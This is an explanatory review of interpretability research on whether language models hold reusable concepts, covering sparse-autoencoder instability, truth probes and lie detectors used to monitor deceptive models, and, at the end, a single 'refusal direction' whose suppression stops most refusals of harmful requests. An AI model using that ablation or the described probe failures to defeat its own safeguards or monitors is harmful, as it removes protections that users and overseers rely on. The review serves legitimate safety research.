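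An experiment with probes trained only on addition came closer to holding the tested feature fixed across tasks. A number n can be placed on a circle of period T at the angle 2πn/T, and the probes recovered the sine and cosine of this angle. The periods that worked best were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which fit decimal numbers rather than the twelve months. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, which gives July. Setting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer to June. Across all the tasks, setting the angles this way shifted the answers towards the chosen targets.

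The periods also explain the answers that were too high by 100. Because 100 is a multiple of every period, 14 and 114 have the same angles on all six circles. The error follows directly from the proposed representation, so it is good evidence for that representation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds in calendar questions.

The steering experiments should carry less weight than the patching experiments, which moved activations from real prompts without amplifying them. To steer the model, the researchers multiplied the radius of the circles by ten, and they acknowledge that needing such strength suggests these features alone may not override the rest of the computation. They also used each task's own subspace to choose which periods to change.

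The model reuses a representation of a number here. Later layers may still use the weekday circle at the position of the word "Monday" to identify the day, but this model does not do the arithmetic by rotating that circle. Two models could therefore have equally clear circles and use them differently.

### One grammatical property in several sentence types

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing needs to follow the verb. "I know that the man liked" is missing an object, such as "him". Linguists call a displaced phrase like "who" a filler and the empty position after the verb a gap. The same pattern occurs in sentences that look different, such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

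Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models use a common mechanism for seven filler-gap constructions. They trained a single-direction version of DAS at each layer and word position in three Pythia models. Copying the activation's component along that direction from a sentence with a filler into a matching sentence without one should make the model expect a gap. They trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. They also trained it on one construction at a time.

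The experiments included two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs that differ in whether they need an object, such as "ran" and "liked". The model again chose between a full stop and a word like "him", so a direction that only promoted full stops would have affected this control too. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on the held-out constructions than on either control at every word position.

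The transfer was incomplete, and it was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy (for example, "who" with "who" rather than "who" with "what"), even within one construction. Standard accounts of gaps don't give animacy this role, so the direction apparently also carries some information about the kind of filler. Directions from single-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences. They worked at the first three positions, where a left-to-right model has not yet received any input that distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, then failed around the first verb and recovered towards the second.

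Directions trained on common constructions tended to transfer better, and rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions trained on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues propose that models develop robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the study covers only seven constructions and two of them are exceptions to the pattern, which they explain by linguistic similarity.

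The experiment meets the requirement of a frozen item better than most, but it is a weaker test of reuse across tasks because the model always decides the same thing, whether to expect an object, in every construction. A stronger test would change the direction and then ask the model whom the man liked.

Solinsky and Pakhomov's results on plural nouns have the same limit. They measured how much of the difference in verb preference between a singular and a plural sentence one latent could account for. If B is the preference for singular verbs, the strength of a change from plural to singular is

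(B(plural sentence, latent set to singular) − B(plural sentence)) / (B(singular sentence) − B(plural sentence))

A value of 1 means the change makes the preference fully singular. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the main plural latent gave values of 0.46 for sentences like "The man that the dog sees", 0.33 for "The man in the park" and 0.88 for the verb inside a relative clause. The opposite change gave 0.69, 0.67 and 0.96. One latent thus affected agreement in all three sentence types, though not equally.

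They trained this SAE on the model's embeddings, which depend only on the word and not on the sentence around it. The latent therefore had to have the same value for "dogs" in every sentence, so its constancy is not evidence of abstraction. Later layers' use of the latent in all three sentence types is informative.

### Reusing a content and reusing an operation

A model can also reuse a component across tasks when that component carries no particular content. For example, an attention head that copies earlier words may copy "apple" in a recipe and "carburettor" in a manual, but it represents neither apples nor carburettors.

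In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) borrow the terms "value" and "pointer" from programming to describe this difference. A value-like latent is tied to information such as a country, while a pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. To find pointer-like latents in Gemma-2-2B, they used tasks that involved copying arbitrary word sequences, choosing labels from trigger words, and making simple deductions with invented words like "storpist". A translation task combined a pattern set by the prompt with knowledge of vocabulary.

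They kept the latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples and checked that this held across prompt families. In one type of SAE, they found five latents for copying and nine for labelling. The reported overlap of 0.40 implies that the two sets shared four latents. Removing the nine labelling latents together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine control latents with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Removing the selected latents reduced accuracy more than removing controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, but the effect was sometimes small. In another SAE, accuracy was 95.7 per cent after removing the copying latents and 98.3 per cent after removing controls.

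These figures show overlap between tasks and causal use within each task, but not quite reuse, because Hoang and colleagues removed each task's own set on that same task. A direct test would remove only the four shared latents on both tasks, or remove latents found on copying during the labelling task. The controls could also match the selected set's activity only approximately, because every latent that met the activity criterion was already in that set.

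One could test whether a reused latent carries content by patching it between two copying prompts. If moving its value from a prompt that repeats "apple" to one that repeats "car" makes the model write "apple", the latent carries the word. If the model still writes "car", but removing the latent disrupts copying in both prompts, the latent supports the copying operation. Hoang and colleagues did not run this comparison but looked for a related difference in the effects on the output.

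They removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change Δ in the scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens. The average cosine between these changes shows whether they point the same way:

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs of contexts i and j

A value near 1 means that removing the latent always makes the same tokens more likely and the same others less likely. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like selections and 25 of the 10,632 value-like selections with enough data had such a consistent effect. Value-like latents had effects confined to a few dimensions more often than pointer-like latents did, but most effects in both groups were diffuse or fitted none of the simple patterns.

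This variation in effects is a problem for anyone looking for a steering vector, but it is not evidence against concepts. A representation of France that several tasks share should favour "Paris" when the question is about the capital and "French" when it is about the language, so its effects should vary. A latent that always promoted the same tokens would look more like an instruction to say a certain word. The relevant test is whether one can predict the effect from the content and the task, which C does not measure.

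The value-like group is also a poor sample of concepts. Hoang and colleagues selected it with a mask trained to change a city's country. In one SAE, the mask selected 12,900 of about 65,500 latents, which is too many for all of them to represent countries. Many presumably contributed little or nothing, and 5,185 had measurable effects in fewer than eight contexts.

### Objections to interventions

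Steering can push a model into states that no text would produce, and its behaviour there may not reflect its ordinary operation. The usual solution is to take the new value from a run on another input, as RAVEL does. Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions set activations to values that never occur, whereas this kind uses values that the item can take. The combination of values may still be new, because no ordinary text gives the model the country of Tokyo together with everything else about Paris. But an experiment has to separate correlated properties to show which of them matters. The practical compromise is to change the item within its natural range first and report how the effect grows with the strength of the intervention.

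Even a natural value can mislead when researchers patch a subspace. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the problem in 2023. Let u be a direction that varies with the content but that no later layer reads. Let w be one that later layers do read but that has the same value on all the inputs, so that it normally plays no part in the task. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. A search that looks for the largest effect might then find

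v = (u + w)/√2

If the two inputs differ by δu, patching along v adds

(v · δu)v = (δ/2)(u + w)

to the activations. The output changes because of the w component, although w carried no information about the content. The idle direction supplied the information, and the dormant one supplied the effect.

A simple check is to compare the effect of patching the subspace with the effect of copying the entire activation vector that contains it. If the subspace has a much larger effect, something is wrong. Here, copying the entire vector would do nothing, because the two vectors differ only along u and nothing downstream uses u. Patching w alone would also do nothing, because it has the same value in both runs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov's definition also classifies some intuitively good explanations as illusions, and that the examples found in practice came from how the researchers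 had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Whoever is right about the definition, a frozen test with many possible answers makes such a coincidence less likely. A single dormant direction could push a model towards plural verbs, but it could hardly produce the right month for many different sums.

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2025. They proved that if researchers may use any function, however complicated, to map a network's activations onto the steps of an algorithm, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. They also fitted mappings to language models with random weights and achieved perfect intervention scores on a task that those models could not perform.

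If every input gives the network a different activation vector, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input, look up what the algorithm would do next, and select an activation that leads to the desired output. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm, the score provides no evidence about the network's own computation.

The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping to linear subspaces, as the experiments on calendars and grammar did. Feucht and colleagues used at most 16 dimensions per subspace, and Boguraev and colleagues used one. But a model might represent some content in ways that a linear subspace misses, so a failed search under this restriction is not evidence that the model lacks the representation.

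A better reply is to test the mapping on a task it was not fitted to, because this test works even if the mapping is not linear. A lookup table built from sums, for example, has no entries for a task about months. Researchers should also repeat the fitting on an untrained copy of the network. If the mapping does as well there on held-out tasks, the results tell them about the mapping rather than the model.

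## Whether a single unit carries the concept

Every test of causal use and reuse starts with the choice of an item, such as a latent, a direction or a subspace. The phrase "the model's concept of French" implies that there is one right item. Neurons are poor candidates because many are polysemantic, and Freiesleben's evidence from image classifiers also counts against single units. SAE latents, which researchers hoped would be better units, often differ between two SAEs trained on the same model, and some stay inactive in cases that their labels plainly cover.

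### Larger dictionaries split latents

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary often replaces a latent for a broad property, such as mathematics, with several narrower ones, such as algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training probes that could read only k latents. If increasing k by one raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they counted the feature as split.

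This kind of split does little harm, because anyone can find both latents and use them together. But it makes the number of latents for a property depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one to test whether some dictionary size gives the correct list of latents. Some of the moved latents improved the smaller SAE, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Others could only replace latents it already had.

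Larger dictionaries do not yield indivisible units either. Leask trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many latents break down into combinations of others. Chanin and colleagues mention a latent for "Einstein" that breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask advises choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, which is sensible for sorting headlines but doesn't help determine how many concepts the model has.

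### Absorption as a failure of coverage

That latent encodes the first letter of "Einstein" because of a process Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations with as little latent activity as possible. When one property always comes with another, the SAE can reduce that activity by representing both with a single latent.

Let f₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and f₂ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activations for "short" are then f₁ + f₂. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

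z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · h), with decoder vector f₁

z₂ = ReLU(f₂ · h), with decoder vector f₂ + δf₁

On "short", z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ whatever δ is. The total activity, however, is 2 − δ, so the SAE does best when δ is 1 and the "starts with S" latent is completely silent on "short". Over a whole dataset, the average activity of the two latents is

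p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both properties and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. In one of their artificial datasets, the general property occurred in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. Full absorption lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25, and the general latent misses a fifth of the cases it should detect. An SAE trained on this data learned exactly that solution. When the specific property sometimes occurred alone, absorption was only partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

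Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, activates instead. The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first subtracted the "S" direction from the latent's vector, removing what was left had no significant effect.

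Latent 6510 therefore fails the condition of coverage. The gap is easy to miss because a list of the latent's strongest activations would show only tokens that start with "S". Causal tests can also mislead, because the same direction carries the first letter whether or not latent 6510 activates, but the SAE has divided that direction between latents. If researchers turned off latent 6510 and the model still spelled "short", they might wrongly conclude that the model has no common representation of first letters.

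Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. But the measure relies on a probe trained on correct labels. These are easy to get for first letters, but nobody has reliable ones for a property such as deception, where missed cases would matter much more.

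### Different seeds give different latents

Training an SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same latent in the other SAE.

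For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its best match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

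Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. So some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual latents by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder vector appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares four SAE designs with 16,384 latents each and similar numbers of active latents.

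| SAE design | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results are less alarming than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. The unstable latents also matter less, since removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The automatic labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents. Many of the latents that appear with only some seeds would therefore have been weak candidates for concepts anyway.

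Stability is useful as a test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic labels for the SAEs' latents could still score well. However, a stable latent is not necessarily a good unit. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so many SAEs could have latents that miss the same cases. Two SAEs can also perform equally well with different latents, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

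### Isolating a concept and changing it alone

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best latent for a concept in one SAE can change that concept without changing others. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four labelled properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two properties, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often to test whether the methods would still separate them. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used linear probes for comparison.

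Most latents that were informative about any of the labeled properties were informative about only one, but each property was spread over many latents. A probe's accuracy usually kept improving until it used about ten latents. Supervised probes tracked the properties better than any single latent did, except when two properties almost always occurred together. By these measures, the SAEs separated the concepts from one another well, even though they split each concept across many latents.

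Mueller and colleagues then took the latent that best matched each value, such as "past tense", fixed it at five times its maximum and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every property. They defined selectivity as

|change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of the other properties|

A latent that affected only its target would have an extremely high score. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and how strongly the two properties were correlated in the training data. So in every configuration, the unintended changes together were larger on average than the intended one.

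Although a score of 0.25 looks low, it means that the target changes about twice as much as the average unrelated value. The denominator sums the changes in every value that belongs to another property, which is seven to nine of the 11 values across the four properties. A latent that changed every value equally would therefore score between 0.11 and 0.14. The latents are somewhat selective, but not nearly enough for anyone to adjust one property without checking the rest.

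Some of the side effects may reflect the model's knowledge of style. Scientific prose uses the passive more than fantasy does, so a representation of science might reasonably make the passive more likely. The interventions also pushed the latents far outside their normal range. In addition, a latent that detects a property in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tried choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output. They used simple sentences and small models, so their scores are weak evidence of how often steering fails in practice.

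Their most surprising result was that steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. They conclude that the latents work in disjoint subspaces even though each affects several concepts. The claim about disjoint subspaces is doubtful, because additivity doesn't require them. If a probe reads w · h and two interventions add v₁ and v₂ to h, the reading changes by w · v₁ + w · v₂, even if v₁ and v₂ point in nearly the same direction. The result does show that the later layers respond almost linearly to these changes.

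### Sets of latents and the meaning of a phrase

If each concept is spread over several latents, the set of active latents might represent meaning better than any one of them. In the simplest version of this idea, the set for "yellow shovel" contains the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that wide enough SAEs can behave this way on artificial data. Grouping passages of real text by their sets of active latents also gave sensible results, such as putting reports of political conferences together.

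They next compared the sets with human judgments about categories, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for either. In Gemma 3 270M, this measure recovered category boundaries no better than the cosine between ordinary activations. Within most categories, its correlation with people's typicality ratings was close to zero.

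For the main experiment, Bolik and colleagues put 200 nouns into sentences like "This is a shovel" and added up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time. They always recorded the latents at the noun itself. If F₀ is the set active for the bare noun and Fₖ the set after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

|F₀ \ Fₖ| / |F₀|

where F₀ \ Fₖ contains the latents in F₀ that are missing from Fₖ. This share was typically between 20 and 60 per cent, and it grew with the number of adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the sets of latents changed much more than the meaning of the noun did.

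Some of the loss may be harmless. After an adjective is added, the noun no longer directly follows "a", so a latent for that grammatical pattern should turn off. The measure also counts weak and strong latents equally. About 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to their activation threshold at the noun, and few were strongly suppressed. If most of them were only weakly active to begin with, the loss would be much smaller when weighted by activity. Replacing "shovel" with "piano" would provide a baseline. If that lost nearly all the latents, a loss of 30 per cent from adding "yellow" would be less worrying.

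Absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces the general one, does not seem to explain the result, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed broadly the same losses. Bolik and colleagues found a better partial explanation by looking across layers. Around the middle of the model, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation, usually at the same noun. The model had apparently already represented those properties, which an SAE trained on a single layer cannot show.

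### Whether the SAE or the model is unstable

The differences between seeds must come from the SAEs, since the language model never changed. Absorption in the case of "short" is also a fault of the SAE, since the model kept using the same direction. Neither result shows that the model lacks a unified representation.

If a model represents something in a plane, no single pair of directions is the correct one, because any two perpendicular vectors in that plane describe it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also recovered the plane that the 20 shared, but the individual latents for those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

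They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2, where unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same subspace. But that subspace's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the whole space's. Any subspace that large contains about 60 per cent of a random vector's squared length, so some overlap is unavoidable. The plane shows how instability can arise but probably doesn't explain all of it, as Gerasimov and colleagues concede.

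The cause of the instability is harder to identify in the results on adjectives. Putting "yellow" before the noun changes the activations at the noun, and the change in the SAE's latents may accurately reflect this. One could test this by checking whether a direction fitted to "shovel" with labels stays constant while the latents change. If it does, the instability comes from the SAE.

### Other candidates for the vehicle

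A concept could be a subspace. Researchers already treated numbers this way in the calendar experiments, where they moved sums between tasks. If so, the individual latents are arbitrary axes, and only the subspace as a whole has to be the same across formats and tasks. But a large enough subspace contains almost everything, so anyone who claims that a subspace carries a concept has to state its number of dimensions and show that a smaller one would not do.

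A concept may also be represented by a curved set of points, such as a circle for the days of the week. The whole circle would then represent "day of the week", with "Monday" at one place on it. An SAE can only approximate a curve with straight directions. If it uses one latent at a time, it needs ten to approximate every point on a circle with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and 23 for at least 0.99. A larger dictionary would therefore split the circle into shorter arcs without adding any new concepts.

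A group of latents could also carry a concept. For "starts with S", the group would include latent 6510 and the latents that have absorbed the letter, such as the one for "short". Together they cover the words that latent 6510 misses, but almost any list of latents can cover a property if it is long enough. This group is more than a list because its members all add the same direction, which the model then uses to name the letter. Without such a common effect, "concept" would only describe how a researcher had sorted the latents.

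If the lost latents in Bolik and colleagues' experiment had their effect in earlier layers, a pattern across several layers may carry the concept. The concept would then resemble a process more than a stored item, and no single layer would contain all of it. Testing this would require intervening at several layers and showing that the stages depend on each other. Otherwise, researchers could mistake unrelated latents for parts of one concept.

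All these proposals still face the earlier problem that a plain sum of directions cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine a vector f for each item (the filler) with a vector r for its position or grammatical role:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the filler from any role. This would solve the problem, because John's vector f would be the same in both sentences. But if the two role vectors are perpendicular, John as subject and John as object are also perpendicular in the combined space. An SAE might then assign them separate latents, and a researcher would see splitting where the model has one concept, the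 filler, which never appears in the activations by itself.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure, followed by a linear map, to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 60 per cent of the variance in three large language models and over 90 per cent in three models that produce sentence embeddings. But if the filler vectors have enough dimensions, the map can give each occupation unrelated vectors as subject and as object and still fit just as well. A more convincing test would fit the structure with some occupations appearing only as subjects, then predict the activations when they appear as objects.

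### The strong feature hypothesis

The search for the right latents often rests on a stronger assumption, which combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction stands for one thing people can understand. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, named this the strong feature hypothesis and criticised it in 2024. If this hypothesis were true, a complete catalogue of directions would completely describe the model. Smith accepted only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis.

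He argues that the world does not come divided into simple concepts. For example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or part of "dog". A larger SAE can also hide structure. A model that combines three colours with three shapes needs six features, but a large SAE might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme case, it could have one latent for every example in its training data.

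Smith also argued, following Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program contains the search procedure and the resulting choice, but perhaps no item that stands for the reason. If every piece of knowledge required an explicit representation, the program would also need one for how to use that representation, and so on without end. Some knowledge must therefore be built into how the mechanism works, without being explicitly represented.

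One commenter replied that no current experiment could distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose directions people cannot understand. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that can't easily be described in terms of single directions would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the circular representations of weekdays. Another commenter suggested that we should expect directions wherever a model has to combine properties and make decisions about them in the same layer. That is a good reason to look for directions there, but it doesn't imply that the whole computation consists of them. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, though he still considered SAEs useful for exploration.

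The strong sense of "concept" does not depend on the strong feature hypothesis. A model can have one reusable representation of French even if much of its other knowledge has no separate representation. However, Smith's chess example limits what researchers can infer from behaviour. If a model treats French consistently only because many separate mechanisms happen to produce matching results, researchers will not find a single part that carries the concept, however good the SAE.

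## Truth, refusal and emotion: which word the evidence supports

If a language model had one representation of truth, developers could read it to find out whether the model believes what it tells them. A representation of refusal might show that the model regards a request as harmful, and one of desperation might show that the model is about to cheat. Researchers have reported directions with all three names. Each direction separates the examples used to find it, and changing it changes what the model does. But a monitor has to work on text that nobody selected for the purpose, so it matters what each direction represents.

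*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, uses "concept" in the label sense, for any feature that people can understand, including behaviours and personality traits. It describes steering as a way for researchers to become more confident that they have found the right representation. One of its examples is an honesty vector, made by comparing prompts that tell a model to be honest with prompts that tell it to lie. Steering with this vector may well make answers more truthful. But the two sets of prompts also differ in their instructions, so the vector could represent "I have been told to lie", which would be no use for catching a model that lies without being told to. The labels "truth", "refusal" and "emotion" all have a version of this problem.

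### One direction for truth on many topics

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models have a single representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence forms. They limited "truth" to the truth or falsehood of factual statements, and chose statements so simple that the models could very probably classify them correctly, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

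Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model might store whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced the activations at one layer and position with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacement had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, so they looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

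The researchers computed a direction for each dataset by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They tested whether directions from one dataset also worked on others, both for classifying statements and for changing the model's output. They report that the directions transferred between topics and that interventions with them made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

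A direction that only tracked how probable a statement sounds could produce some of this. Among affirmative statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. Among the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Negated statements can therefore separate truth from probability. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to probable and improbable text that states no facts.

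Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that the probe detected some property that matches truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Their objection also applies to properties that changing a statement's grammar cannot separate from truth. Nearly all simple, uncontroversial true statements are also widely believed, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their data could not distinguish truth from common belief. Popular misconceptions could, because they are widely believed but false. If a model has learned that bulls do not see red, its activations for "Bulls hate the colour red" should fall on the false side of a truth direction and on the widely believed side of a common-belief direction.

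### What negation revealed

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximated the activations for a statement about topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τg + τpq

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". The vectors g and q are the same for all topics. Bürger and colleagues call g the general truth direction and q the polarity-sensitive one.

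For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(g + q). For negated ones it is 2(g − q). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will therefore learn something close to g + q, and its success on negated ones depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

If q is as long as g, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If q is longer, the probe labels true statements false and false ones true.

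The same expression describes a pattern that Marks and Tegmark observed but did not fully explain. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally aligned. This corresponds to q being longer than g at first, then the same length, then shorter. If g and q are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is −0.6 when q is twice as long as g, and 0.6 when it is half as long.

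The vector q also has a natural interpretation. The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), so it indicates whether the statement would be true without the "not". A model could hardly evaluate the negated sentence without such information. Alternatively, q may track something cruder, such as how closely the model associates Paris with France, as Marks and Tegmark suggested. On either interpretation, the affirmative-only probe failed because it mixed two properties that the model could distinguish but that always coincide when no sentence contains "not".

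Bürger and colleagues fitted g and q on five of their six topics and tested them on the sixth. They measured the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Along g, this chance was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along q, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction, g, also separated true from false in German translations and in pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The researchers also found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma and Mistral families. A detector built on this analysis reached 94 per cent accuracy both on factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios, although it was trained only on simple statements.

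This is strong evidence for a direction, because the same line separates true from false statements on topics and in sentence types that were not used to fit it. Together with Marks and Tegmark's interventions, it also supports calling truth a feature that affects the models' judgments of simple facts.

### Changes of wording and context

Adding "not" to a statement or joining it to another changes its meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) instead changed only the presentation of statements from four datasets, in several ways that made them look less and less like the models' training text. It measured how well true and false statements still separated in four families of models, and concluded that the separation depends on superficial resemblance to the training text.

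A truth probe can fail on a reworded statement because the model no longer represents whether the statement is true, or because it represents this along a different direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* used two probes of the activations, one linear and one a small neural network, and a third measure based on the model's next-word probabilities. The third measure is useful here because a badly fitted probe cannot cause a drop in it.

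*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which a probe for truth failed even though the model's activations still contained the information. When a model complies with a request for honest answers, the truth of a statement coincides with the answer the model is about to give, so a probe fitted only in such contexts may follow either one. Distinguishing the two requires a context in which the model has reason to say something false. A probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, at the same position, where the narrower probe had failed. However, the paper does not claim to have ruled out that the narrower probe was following features of the output.

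It also cites work by others in which a change of style alone brought standard truth probes for a 27-billion-parameter model down to chance. Another finding it cites is that a change of context rotates and rescales the truth direction rather than destroying it. If the rotation is the same for every topic, truth is equivariant in these models. The models might then lose nothing, but a monitor with one fixed direction would work less well, because it would have to identify the context and then apply the right rotation.

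*Did you lie?* (2026) tests a probe that reads the activations at a model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, "Did you lie in the last message". On a varied set of deceptive answers, the median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82. It was 0.79 both when the question asked whether the model had been honest and when it asked whether the answer was truthful.

These results show that the method works with different wordings, but they provide little evidence about whether one representation works across them, because each wording had its own trained probe. A more informative test would train a probe on "Did you lie?" and apply it unchanged to "Were you being honest?", which reverses the correct answers. A probe that had learned to detect "yes" would then classify every lie as honest, while one that had learned to detect lying would still work.

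### A direction that controls refusal

The refusal direction has clearer effects than any truth direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that made the model refuse harmless requests when they strengthened it and stopped most refusals of harmful requests when they suppressed it.

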